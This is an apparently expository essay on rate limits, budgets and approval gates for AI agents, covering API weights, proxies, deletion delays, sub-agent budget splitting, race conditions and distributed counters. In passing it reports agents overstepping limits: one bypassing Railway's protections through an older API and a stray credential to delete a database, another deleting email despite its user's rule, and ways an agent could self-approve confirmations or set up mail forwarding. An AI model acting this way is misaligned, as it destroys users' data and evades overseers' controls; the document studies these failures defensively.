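GitHub weights requests for one of its limits. Most requests that read data count as one point and most that write or delete count as five, as GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* explains. A client can use 900 points a minute, enough for 900 reads or 180 writes. GitHub separately limits requests that create content, generally to 80 a minute and 500 an hour, and counts anything the user posts through the website toward those limits. Without them, a client could create content 180 times a minute until it reached GitHub's standard limit of 5,000 requests an hour.

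GitHub counts a deletion as five points whatever the client deletes, though some kinds of request have a different weight that GitHub doesn't publish. Unless deleting a repository is one of these, it uses the same number of points as deleting a label.

A weight can also depend on the size of the request. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* describes this for GraphQL, an interface through which one query can fetch many related items. In its example, a query asks for 100 repositories, up to 50 issues in each and up to 60 labels on each issue. GitHub works out the cost as follows:

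1. Fetching the list of repositories takes one request.
2. Fetching the issues takes one request per repository, or 100.
3. Fetching the labels takes one request per issue, or 5,000.
4. The total is 5,101. GitHub divides this by 100 and rounds it to get 51 points.

A user with 5,000 points an hour can run this query 98 times. An operator could set the points for each deletion request the same way, by the number of records it would remove.

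For large files stored with its Git LFS system, GitHub counts requests instead, and one request covers 100 files by default. A limit of 3,000 requests a minute therefore lets a client upload or download 300,000 files a minute.

An operator who relies on Gmail's weights is using weights made for another purpose, because Google describes its quota units as a measure of resource usage. A user's limit of 6,000 units a minute would cover any one row of this table. The limit of 1,000 messages per bulk request comes from a comparison by Nylas, which makes email tools for developers.

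| Gmail request | Units | Messages per request | Most messages a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one message to the trash | 20 | 1 | 300 |
| Permanently delete one message | 10 | 1 | 600 |
| Permanently delete in bulk | 50 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

Moving messages to the trash one at a time uses 400 times as much quota per message as permanently deleting them in bulk. This may well reflect the load on Google's servers, but to limit harm, permanent deletion should use more quota than trashing. Turning on automatic forwarding, which copies all incoming mail to another address, uses five units, and registering the address uses another 100. With about the quota needed to send one email, an agent could set up a leak that continues after someone has stopped the agent.

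An operator could choose weights that reflect harm better. Suppose an email agent's bucket holds 100 credits, and the agent uses one credit for each message it trashes and 20 for each it permanently deletes. It can then trash at most 100 messages at once or permanently delete five. A request to permanently delete 1,000 messages would need 20,000 credits. The bucket never holds that many, so the limiter refuses the request however long the agent waits. The bucket's capacity limits the size of a single action as well as the burst. This works only if the limiter checks that the bucket holds enough credits before admitting a request. If it admits any request while some credit is left and lets the balance go negative, the agent can permanently delete all 1,000 messages in one request.

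### Where the limiter has to sit

Limits on model calls hardly restrict an agent that writes scripts, and a limiter in the program that runs the agent may not restrict it much either. If a script moves 10,000 emails to the trash, that program may register only one command, while Gmail receives 10,000 requests, or ten if the script uses bulk requests. A limiter must inspect those requests, and the list of messages in each, to count the emails.

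Where a script's tools run also affects what a limiter in the customer's program can count. With Anthropic's feature for calling tools from code, the script pauses at each tool call while the customer's program carries it out. Anthropic labels each call with the run of code that made it, so the customer can count every action and see which script caused it. AWS publishes a sample design that instead loads the tools into the isolated environment where the script runs. The script calls them there directly, so the limiter would count one run of code, however many tools the script calls.

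A limiter that counts every tool call still misses requests that an agent sends without using the tools. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side of the PocketOS incident. Railway had built protections into its dashboard and its tools for agents, but the agent bypassed them by sending a request directly to an older part of the API. If Cursor had its own delete tool, a limiter inside it would not have counted that request.

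The service that carries out the effect should therefore keep the count. Crane similarly argued that the system prompt is only advice to the model and that enforcement has to happen at the API and in its tokens. For example, Google applies Gmail's daily sending limit to a user's messages across all programs, including its own website, so an agent that switches from the API to another mail program gets no new allowance.

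Most operators can't change how Gmail counts, but they can put a proxy between the agent and Gmail. The proxy holds the credential for the email account, counts the messages in each request, and passes on those within the limit. The agent has no credential of its own, so it has to go through the proxy. This fails if the agent can find another credential, as happened at PocketOS.

The gog tool can be restricted at the service or on the agent's side. In the January version, a user could connect an account with read-only permission, and Google would then refuse any changes. OpenClaw's later documentation also describes a read-only option for individual commands, which blocks changes before the request leaves the computer. This option helps prevent mistakes, but an agent that writes its own commands could leave it out. The project also offers versions of the tool with restrictions built in.

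### Harm that doesn't follow the count

One objection to weights is that they are guesses. Nobody can say how many trashed emails are as bad as one wrong payment, and the answer would differ between companies.

A wrong guess about the harm an action can do still leaves the total harm bounded, but the bound is wrong by the same factor. Suppose an operator assumes that a deleted email does at most $1 of harm and allows 100 deletions. If the true figure is $10, the agent can do $1,000 of harm instead of $100. Operators can avoid some of the guessing by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, as GitHub does for new content. An agent might have limits of 20 deletions, 50 recipients and $200 a day. The operator then doesn't have to weigh these harms against each other, though a faulty agent could use up all three limits.

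The objection is much stronger for harms that don't grow with the count. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the first message does nearly all the damage, so a limit of one email a day hardly helps. The stranger can use the password as often as the service allows, and none of that activity counts against the agent's limit. The inequality still holds, but h now has to cover everything the password gives access to.

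For secrets, it is better to limit what the agent can reach. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens all had full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, down to a single environment, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to the test environment might have prevented the deletion. Railway's newer connection for agents leaves no tokens on the user's disk and uses short-lived ones, which a thief could use only briefly if they leaked.

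### Size limits, approval and delay

For other actions, the usual answer is to limit how much one action can do, and to treat irreversible actions separately.

A size limit makes h finite. If each request can delete at most s records, E(t) requests can delete at most s × E(t). For example, if a sliding-window log allows ten requests an hour and each request can delete at most 20 emails, an agent can delete at most 200 emails an hour. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with only a size limit can split a large deletion into many small ones.

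Services often limit the size of requests already, but mostly to protect their servers. Gmail's maximum of 1,000 messages per bulk request would not have helped Yue, who lost hundreds of messages. GitHub limits a GraphQL query to 100 items from any one list, but allows up to 500,000 items in total.

Size limits don't work for things that can't be divided, such as a whole database, but a delay can help. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a volume deletion requested through its API, and users can undo it in the meantime. *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change, which extended a rule that already applied to deletions in the dashboard. The difference between API and dashboard deletions had surprised another customer 11 days before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee told that customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

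Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. Under these rules, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but it could have recovered its data by undoing the deletion. Since one call could then have done no worse than interrupt the service, a limit on the number of such calls would be useful.

The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. The agent deleted PocketOS's database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed quickly because customers needed the data, but a company that used its database only on weekdays might not have found out until Monday, after the delay had ended. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so if Yue's agent only trashed and archived her emails, she could have restored them.

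A delay also fails if the agent can end it early. An agent that can permanently delete email can bypass the trash, so the operator should withhold that permission. According to Nylas, Google has a narrower permission that allows trashing but not permanent deletion. The January version of gog requested the broader permission by default. Later versions require the user to grant it separately, and OpenClaw recommends the trash unless the user intends to delete permanently.

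Some actions, such as bank transfers, may be impossible to undo, so a person can approve each one beforehand. Yue had asked for this, but her rule existed only as text in the agent's conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and if it has access to the inbox, it can also reply to an email. Similarly, according to the later gog documentation, some destructive commands ask for confirmation, but adding "--force" to the command supplies it. The approval has to come through an account or device that the agent can't use, and the service has to refuse the action without it.

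## What happens when the work is split across agents, keys or accounts?

An agent with a large job often starts sub-agents and divides the work among them. If each sub-agent has its own limiter, the limits add up.

Le Boudec gives the rule for network traffic: if every stream stays within its own envelope, the combined stream stays within the sum of the envelopes. So N agents, each with a token bucket of capacity b and refill rate r, can make at most

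N(b + rt)

calls in any interval of length t. They reach this maximum if all the buckets are full and the agents act at the same moment. With the earlier bucket of 60 credits and one new credit a second, one email agent can send 60 emails at once. Twenty sub-agents with a bucket each can send 1,200 at once and 2,400 in the first minute, though each of them obeys a nominal limit of 60 a minute.

Twenty unrelated people would hardly ever use their full allowances in the same second, but twenty sub-agents are much more likely to, because one parent agent starts them together and a mistake in its instructions can affect them all.

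Other limits add up too. Twenty fixed windows of 60 emails a minute allow a burst of 2,400 emails around the start of a minute, and twenty concurrency limits of ten calls allow 200 calls in progress at once.

If all the sub-agents share one bucket, together they can still make at most b + rt calls in any period of length t, because the limiter counts every call regardless of which agent made it. Twenty agents can then send a total of 60 emails at once and 120 in the first minute, the same as one agent.

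### Four ways to divide an allowance

To limit twenty sub-agents to a combined burst of 60 emails and a combined average of 60 a minute, an operator can have them share one bucket, give each agent a fixed share of the limit, or use a hierarchy, in which every call must pass both the agent's own limit and the group's. The table compares these options with giving each agent a full bucket.

| Arrangement | All 20, at once | All 20, in ten seconds | All 20, in a minute | One agent alone, in a minute |
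|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bucket each: 60 credits, 60 more a minute | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 120 |
| One shared bucket: 60 credits, 60 more a minute | 60 | 70 | 120 | 120 |
| Fixed share each: 3 credits, 3 more a minute | 60 | 60 | 120 | 6 |
| Hierarchy: 10 credits each, 12 more a minute, plus the shared bucket | 60 | 70 | 120 | 22 |

With a shared bucket, one agent can starve the rest. Once the bucket is empty, each new credit goes to whichever agent asks first. If a faulty agent retries ten times a second and the other nineteen each retry once a second, all at random moments, the faulty agent gets about a third of the credits.

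Fixed shares prevent starvation but waste capacity. If only one of the twenty agents has emails to send, it can send only three a minute on average, while the other 57 credits go unused.

The hierarchy has milder versions of both problems. A faulty agent can take at most 12 of the 60 new credits a minute, which leaves 48 for the others, but five faulty agents can take them all. An agent working alone can average 12 emails a minute instead of three. This is usually the best of the four for containing harm, because the agent's own limit helps when one agent goes wrong and the group limit helps when they all do.

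A limiter that queues calls can avoid both starving agents and wasting capacity by taking calls from each agent's queue in turn, as some network schedulers do. An agent working alone then gets the full rate, while each of twenty busy agents gets a twentieth of it. As with any queue, whoever stops the agents also has to clear the waiting calls.

### Organisations, workspaces and projects

Anthropic and OpenAI both have hierarchies of limits. In Anthropic's example, an organisation can use 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000, so a runaway agent in that workspace leaves at least 10,000 for the other workspaces. Workspace limits can add up to more than the organisation's limit, which always applies. Two workspaces with limits of 30,000 each could therefore use the full 40,000 and leave none for a third.

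A workspace with no limit of its own can use the organisation's whole allowance, so by default all workspaces share one bucket. Creating more API keys inside the organisation doesn't enlarge it. A spending limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic runs on its own servers, but the organisation's spending limit does cover those sessions.

OpenAI's sample response shows an overall limit of 150,000 model tokens and a project limit of 60,000, so two projects at their limits would leave 30,000 for everyone else. OpenAI also advises customers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for their own users, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

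### Giving part of a budget to a sub-agent

Delegation can also multiply a cumulative cap. Suppose an agent may send 100 emails for a task and starts four sub-agents, each with its own 100-email limit. Together, the five can send 500. If each sub-agent starts four more the same way, there are 21 agents, which can send 2,100. To keep the total at 100, each agent has to subtract from its own budget whatever it gives a sub-agent.

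Sub-agents can together spend more than their parent's limit even if none of their individual limits is higher than the parent's. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses AIP, an identity system for agents. Each AIP credential carries a dollar ceiling, which drops as one agent delegates to the next. The ceiling applies to each credential separately and isn't a running balance. An agent with a $50 ceiling could give four sub-agents ceilings of $40 each, and together they could spend $160 unless another program kept the total.

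Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out a conservation rule for this. If a group of agents has a budget B for some resource, and agent j uses cⱼ of it, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N ≤ B.

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as model tokens or web searches. An agent that delegates can enforce it by keeping its own use plus the shares it gives out within its budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) explicitly includes the delegating agent's own use, and checks a whole tree of agents before the first model call.

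Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget and returning each agent's unused share to a common pool. Suppose the parent keeps 10 of its 100 emails in reserve and gives three sub-agents 30 each. One finishes after 12 emails and returns 18, so the pool holds 28. If the parent gives all 28 to a faulty sub-agent, that agent can send 58 emails instead of 30, but the group still can't send more than 100.

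A parent can divide a token bucket in the same way. If its bucket holds up to 60 credits and gains 60 a minute, it can give a sub-agent a bucket that holds 10 and gains 12, and keep one that holds 50 and gains 48. Together, the two buckets allow the same maximum use over any period as the original. But the sub-agent's credits must come out of the parent's bucket. If every new agent gets a full bucket of extra credits, a parent can get around the limit by starting more agents. A Claude Code workflow that used all of its 1,000 permitted agents could send 60,000 emails this way, even if each agent's bucket of 60 never refilled.

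Simple programming mistakes can also break the rule. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which a parent loses whatever allowance it gives a child, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 100 credits could give a child −50 and end up with 150.

*AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, reserves a sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent's budget. A person has to sign the certificate and policy of every new sub-agent, so an agent can't create sub-agents on its own.

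### What the Agent Contracts experiments found

Ye and Tan describe a company whose system of four research agents ran up a $47,000 bill in late 2025, after two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The spending averaged about $3 a minute, which a rate limit loose enough for normal work might well have allowed. At that rate, a cumulative budget of $500 would have stopped the agents in under three hours.

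Four experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models, but only one tested the conservation rule, under which the agents' shares of a budget can't add up to more than the total. In that experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked in turn on 50 topics, once with a total budget of 100,000 model tokens and at most six web searches for the researcher, and once without limits. The rule held in all 50 limited runs.

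That result is about the shares, and an agent can still use more than its share. Ye and Tan's monitor stopped one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000. The monitor checks usage between actions because the number of tokens is known only after a model call ends. If several agents overshoot at once, the group can exceed its total even though the shares were correct. Email is easier to limit because a limiter can count the recipients before anything is sent.

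The paper's best-known figure, a 90% reduction in tokens, comes from a different experiment. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and could see in their prompts how much they had left. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 52.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

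The average and variance that Ye and Tan report imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens. None reached the budget of 50,000, so the budget can't have caused this saving. It must have come from the smaller number of rounds, the prompts or both, though a faulty agent may ignore prompts.

The remaining experiments tested single agents. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, a quality target and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% with no significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit.

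### Returning budget too early

Returning unused budget to a pool is risky when nobody knows whether an action has happened. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a coordinator may make two payments in total:

1. The coordinator gives workers A and B one payment each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
4. The program in charge of A decides that A has died and returns its payment to the pool. B receives it and pays again.
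5. A's original request goes through after all.

Every allocation was correct, but the workers made three payments. Zhu and Wang's remedy is for the coordinator to count A's payment as spent until it gets reliable proof that the payment didn't go through, even if that proof never arrives. Some of the budget may therefore go unused. Their design stayed within the budget in tests with crashes, lost connections and repeated messages, though it assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules.

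If workers lose contact with each other, they can't all remain free to use the same unit of a shared limit without risking exceeding the limit. Giving each worker a fixed share still works then, which is a good reason to accept some idle capacity.

### Splits the limiter can't see

A shared bucket limits only the calls that reach it under its key. An agent with five Gmail accounts can send 10,000 messages a day instead of 2,000. If it can also send through Amazon SES, its SES allowance is added to that, since neither service counts the other's emails. A stray key, like the one the agent found at PocketOS, also starts a new count.

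An operator can prevent most of this by sending all its agents' actions through one proxy with one count. A service that deals with strangers' agents can't do that, so it has to guess which calls belong together. If it treats one party's keys as separate, that party gets the combined limit of all its keys. Treating unrelated users as one party instead restricts people who did nothing wrong. Mozilla (2026) notes that websites sometimes block users of virtual private networks (VPNs) because many share an address and the site counts by address.

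Sometimes no single party is responsible for the combined traffic. Suppose 10,000 people have agents that read the same malicious web page, and each agent sends one email to the address it gives. Every agent is far below its own limit, but the recipient gets 10,000 emails. A limit on how many emails one address can receive would help, as would a limit on the whole platform that runs the agents, although the platform limit would also delay the platform's other users.

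### What ties a key to a person

Per-key limits work only if new keys are hard to get. Mozilla argues that a limit has to depend on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits until they have built up a history, partly to prevent abuse. A second account is therefore less useful at first.

Mozilla sees it as an advantage of subscriptions that they cost an attacker as much as an ordinary user. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) sees this as a weakness, because an attacker can pay. If an account costs $1 and comes with the 60-credit bucket, a burst of 1,200 emails takes 20 accounts and costs $20. That may deter spammers, who need large volumes, but it doesn't limit the harm from someone willing to pay.

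A firm bound requires someone to check that each person has only one identity. Porcelli cites Douceur's earlier result that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many. Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries have to offer their residents. Each person would get a limited number of anonymous proofs, and any program they used would have to stay within that limit. This limit depends on a wallet feature that isn't available yet, and people could still rent out their proofs.

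*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per person, with every agent tied to it so that others can see which agents belong together. This would let a service apply one limit to all of a person's agents, but would also let others track them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in China's national identity system for agents. One body in the system can link all of a person's agents into a single pseudonymous profile, and a forced disclosure would add the person's name. Yet the platforms see no lasting identity, so someone whose agent they ban can register another.

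### Limits on anonymous agents

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes a way to limit the requests each user of an AI platform makes to websites without identifying the user to them. In the basic version, a user logs in to the platform, receives, for example, 100 digital tokens an hour, and uses one for each request to a website. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so neither the website nor the platform can tell later who received which token.

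Limiting how fast users receive tokens does not stop them from saving tokens up. Cloudflare notes that a token remains valid for as long as the issuer keeps the same signing key. If the key lasts a day, an agent could collect 2,400 tokens and use them all at once.

Cloudflare therefore discusses two more flexible credentials. An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make up to N requests to each website, which can be sent in parallel. With N = 100, an agent could send 5,000 requests at once across 50 sites. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden balance. After each request, the website deducts from the balance and issues a new credential, so the holder can make only one request at a time with it. A website can also cut off a suspicious user by not issuing a new credential, which it can't do with ARC alone.

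*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) is a draft specification of ARC for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF working group dropped its work on standardizing ARC in July 2026 because it couldn't find a good version that would protect privacy against quantum computers. An attacker with such a computer could link different requests by the same holder (IETF slides, 2026).

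Engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare are working on a successor. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a trusted party, such as a site where the user has an account, vouches for the user with an endorsement, which the user exchanges for a credential that carries the limit. The service that issues the credential can refuse to accept an endorsement twice, so an agent can't reset its count by asking for a new credential. An agent can use its owner's credential, and the owner then bears the consequences of what the agent does. Several websites can also share one limit, which would close the gap between sites that ARC left open.

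Anonymity makes it harder to stop an agent that has gone wrong. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) explains that a site can limit the rate of an anonymous bot but can't blocklist it or audit its behaviour. If registration is cheap, one bot can also get several credentials without the site noticing. A site that receives 60 harmful requests can't tell from the credentials whether they came from one agent or 60, or whom to warn. The agent may then keep using its allowance until its owner notices the problem.

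## Does a limit hold when many calls arrive at the same moment?

The envelopes so far are for a limiter that handles one call at a time. Agents often make calls in parallel, and a carelessly written limiter can then admit far more of them than its algorithm allows.

The fault occurs because the limiter reads the remaining budget, decides whether to admit the call, and only then writes back the reduced budget. If another call arrives between the read and the write, the limiter checks both calls against the same remaining budget.

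Suppose an email agent has a budget of 10 emails and makes 20 calls at the same moment:

1. The limiter reads the budget once for each call. All 20 readings are 10.
2. Every reading is above zero, so the limiter admits all 20 calls.
3. For each call, the limiter subtracts one from its reading and writes back 9. It does this 20 times.

The agent has sent 20 emails, and the limiter's record shows 9 left. If the agent makes 20 more calls at the same moment, the record drops to 8. After ten rounds, the agent has sent 200 emails on a budget of 10. In Guan's smaller example, two calls both read a counter at 31 and both set it to 32, when it should be 33.

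Many databases can subtract from a stored number in a single step, but this only fixes step 3. The first 20 emails still go out, the budget falls to −10, and the limiter refuses everything afterwards. The agent can send 29 emails if it sends nine one at a time and then makes 20 calls at once while one email is left in the budget. In general, if up to m calls can be between the check and the deduction at once, a budget of B admits up to B + m − 1 calls.

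This gap may last only a millisecond, but if a program checks the budget before a model call and records the cost afterwards, the gap lasts as long as the call. Any call that starts in the meantime is checked against the old budget. A test that sends one call at a time will never reveal this fault. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), which describes a gateway that had to avoid it, points out that the limit fails exactly when parallel load is heaviest.

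### Checking and deducting in one step

The remedy is to check and deduct in one indivisible step. The gateway in that paper runs a short script inside its data store that reads the token bucket, tests it, deducts a credit and returns the decision, and no other request can run in between. With a budget of 10 and 20 simultaneous calls, the first ten runs use up the budget, leaving nothing for the other ten. Guan recommends the same method for Redis, which runs only one script at a time.

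A limiter can also use *compare-and-set*, which writes the new number only if the old one hasn't changed since the limiter read it. If it has changed, the limiter starts again. This is safe but can be slow. If the 20 calls proceed in lockstep, only one write succeeds in each round, and the limiter attempts 155 writes to admit ten calls. Desgats explains that this method was hard for Cloudflare to use because an attack brings many requests at once, so many updates would fail.

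### Reserving the cost before the call

The cost of a model call isn't known until the call ends, so a limiter has to reserve an amount beforehand, as some model providers do.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, separates reservations from checks. A check rejects a call that is too big for the budget but doesn't set anything aside, so two calls can both pass when there is room for only one. A reservation sets aside the call's maximum until the call ends. If the call definitely never started, the system releases the whole amount. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used.

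A limiter must deduct a call from the budget before the call runs, but it can safely refund any unused amount later. If the accounting fails after an email has gone out, correcting the accounts won't unsend the email. *Agent libOS* therefore keeps unsettled reservations in persistent storage so that they survive a crash.

### Budget overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets. They come from public GitHub reports about 21 agent software projects, from 2023 to April 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Most of the other 47 of the catalogue's 110 entries are requests for a budget feature or admissions by maintainers that their project's was missing or broken.

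We can't use the catalogue to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects that had a budget setting or a report of runaway costs, searched them for terms such as "infinite loop", and left out closed products such as Cursor. As a check, he looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without those criteria and found likely cases in 12, though only one person classified them. We can reasonably conclude that separate teams keep running into the same problem.

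Eleven of the 110 entries involve agents that delegate work to others, and Khan reproduced this fault in an experiment. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent, and made one model call each at the same time. In the unprotected version, each call cost 23 units, for a total of 69. The program checked the budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, so all three checks showed the full 60 units available.

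Khan compared this with three protected versions, one of which he tested with two budgets.

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted, of three | Average spent | Runs that overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no protection | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
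| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one part of a program use the counter at a time. The locked Python version reserved 31 units per call, so a second reservation didn't fit. After the first call's refund, 37 units were left, enough for one more call if a sub-agent had asked again. Splitting the budget of 60 gave each sub-agent only 20 units, too few for a call, so it prevented overspending by refusing all the work. The last version had a much shorter prompt, and each call used one unit. Three such calls would have stayed within the budget even without a lock, so the lack of overspending proves little.

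As Khan acknowledges, the 30 runs are also closer to one observation than to 30, because he set the model to give nearly the same response each time. But the fault doesn't depend on chance. When he varied the budget, the unprotected version overspent whenever three calls together cost more than the budget.

A counter with a lock therefore prevented overspending as well as Khan's own type system for budgets in the Rust programming language did. The type system's advantage is that programmers cannot forget the lock. Rust's compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away, and it rejected all three of Khan's translations of the faulty program. This is useful for new Rust software, but none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust.

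Reservations can also leave budget unused. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of calls. In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, it admitted 22 of 40 tasks under a five-cent cap and refused the rest, although the agent had spent only about four cents. Asking the provider for an exact token count makes the estimate much closer but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

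Refunds depend on an accurate report of the cost. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, all the sessions went over, by 138% on average. An email limiter has the same weakness if it refunds a credit whenever the agent reports that a message failed.

### Counting across several servers

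Large services run their limiters on many servers. If each of k servers keeps its own count and an agent's calls can reach all of them, the limits add up as they do for sub-agents, and the agent can get k times the limit. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of ten data centres that each allow a customer 100 megabits a second, so the customer can use 1,000 in total. Giving each server a fixed share of the limit would prevent this, but it would waste capacity as before.

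A central counter with a one-step check is exact, but every call has to wait for its reply. This didn't suit Uber, whose services exchange hundreds of millions of requests a second, because an accurate central count would have needed hundreds of Redis clusters (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026, *Uber's Rate Limiting System*).

Servers can make fewer trips by leasing credits in batches. Rockset's *How We Improved the Concurrency and Scalability of Our Redis Rate Limiting* describes this option: a server reserves a large batch from the central store, spends it locally and then fetches another. Since the central store deducts each batch when it hands it out, the servers together can't exceed a cumulative cap. They can exceed a token bucket's normal burst, because the central bucket refills while the servers still hold unused credits. If k servers hold up to s credits each, the envelope is at most

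b + rt + ks.

If a central bucket holds 60 credits and each of five servers holds ten more, an agent can send 110 emails at once instead of 60.

With *delayed counting*, servers admit calls first and share their counts later. If *a* calls arrive per second and the shared count is *D* seconds old, the servers keep admitting calls for *D* seconds after the total reaches the limit, and so admit about *aD* calls too many. An agent that sends 100 emails a second could exceed a cap of 100 by 300 emails if the delay is three seconds.

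Cloudflare's servers update the count in the background so that requests don't have to wait, according to Desgats. When a client's rate passes the threshold, the limiter sets a flag that makes every server in that data centre start blocking. A server checks only this flag while handling a request. Databricks also admits requests by default and rejects them only because of earlier reports, according to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*. The company considered leased credits but found that they caused complications when a server started up, when leases expired and when credits ran out.

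At Uber, each server drops a share of a caller's requests at random when the caller's total goes over its limit. A caller at 1.5 times its limit loses about a third of its requests. With this system in place, one critical service came through a surge from 22,000 to 367,000 requests a second without slowing down. The totals can be two to three seconds out of date, which Jiang and colleagues say rarely matters except for a very short and extremely high burst. A faulty agent might produce such a burst, and if it finishes within two seconds, all of it may get through.

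An operator can limit the excess by also giving each server a small token bucket. If k servers each have a bucket with capacity b and refill rate r, at most k(b + rD) extra calls get through during the delay D. The table compares these arrangements for five servers and a cumulative cap of 100 emails, when the agent can make 100 calls a second and shared counts are three seconds old.

| Arrangement | Most emails sent | Main drawback |
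|---|---|---|
| Central counter with a one-step check | 100 | Every call waits for the central store |
| Leases of 10 emails per server | 100 | Up to 40 emails may sit unused on other servers |
| Delayed counting, plus a local bucket of 10 credits that gains one a second | 165 | Local buckets may refuse calls while the cap still has room |
| Delayed counting | about 400 | The excess grows with the agent's speed |
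| Separate counters | 500 | The excess grows with the number of servers |

Raghavan and colleagues point out that a limiter spread over several sites can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because news of a call at one site takes time to reach the others. Most operators of agents can use one central counter instead. A thousand agents that each send 60 emails a minute require 1,000 checks a second, far fewer than Uber handles.

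Commercial services often don't promise an exact limit. AWS, for example, describes both the throttles in its API Gateway and the quotas, which cap a client's total over a longer period, as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings".

Spending caps can lag by much more than a few seconds. Google lets customers cap a project's monthly spending on its Gemini models, but the cap takes effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for whatever they use in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). An agent that spends $7 a minute could go $70 over, whether the cap is $10 or $1,000. According to Google's *Billing*, batches and long agent sessions may also exceed the cap.

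OpenAI accepts a similar delay for customers who buy extra usage of Codex or the video app Sora. Cohen (2026), in *Beyond rate limits*, explains that the system deducts from a user's rate limit immediately but from the paid balance slightly later. It updates each account's balance one change at a time, so two requests can't spend the same money. If the delay lets a user overspend, OpenAI refunds the difference. A refund corrects the billing error but can't undo a sent email or a deletion.

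### When the counter is unavailable

If a limiter can't reach its counter, it has to either admit calls without counting them or refuse them all. Uber's servers admit them all. Guan also puts availability first, arguing that losing a few counts is better than dropping all legitimate traffic.

Allowing every call when the limiter fails makes sense for protecting a server but removes any bound on harm. During a one-minute outage, an agent that makes 100 calls a second could send 6,000 emails. The agent could even cause the outage, as ClassDojo's experience with floods of calls suggests. Refusing every call keeps the bound but stops all legitimate work that depends on the limiter.

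The choice can depend on the action. An operator might let agents keep reading email during an outage but refuse deletions and payments. For actions in between, such as sending email, each server could have a small emergency allowance. With five servers and an allowance of two emails each, at most ten emails go out uncounted. The allowance must not renew until the counter is back and has recorded what the agents used. Otherwise, a connection that keeps failing would give them a new allowance each time.

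A crash or a network split can also make a counter wrong. Guan explains that Redis Cluster, which spreads a Redis database over several machines, confirms an update before copying it to a backup. If the main machine crashes in between, the backup takes over with an old count, and agents can make one extra call for each call it missed. If the network splits, two machines may both act as the main one for a while, and an agent that can reach both could use its allowance twice. Losing the record altogether is worse for a cumulative cap, because the count restarts at zero and the agent gets its whole budget again. An operator should therefore keep cumulative counts in a database that saves each change before the limiter admits the call.

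### Refused calls that come back

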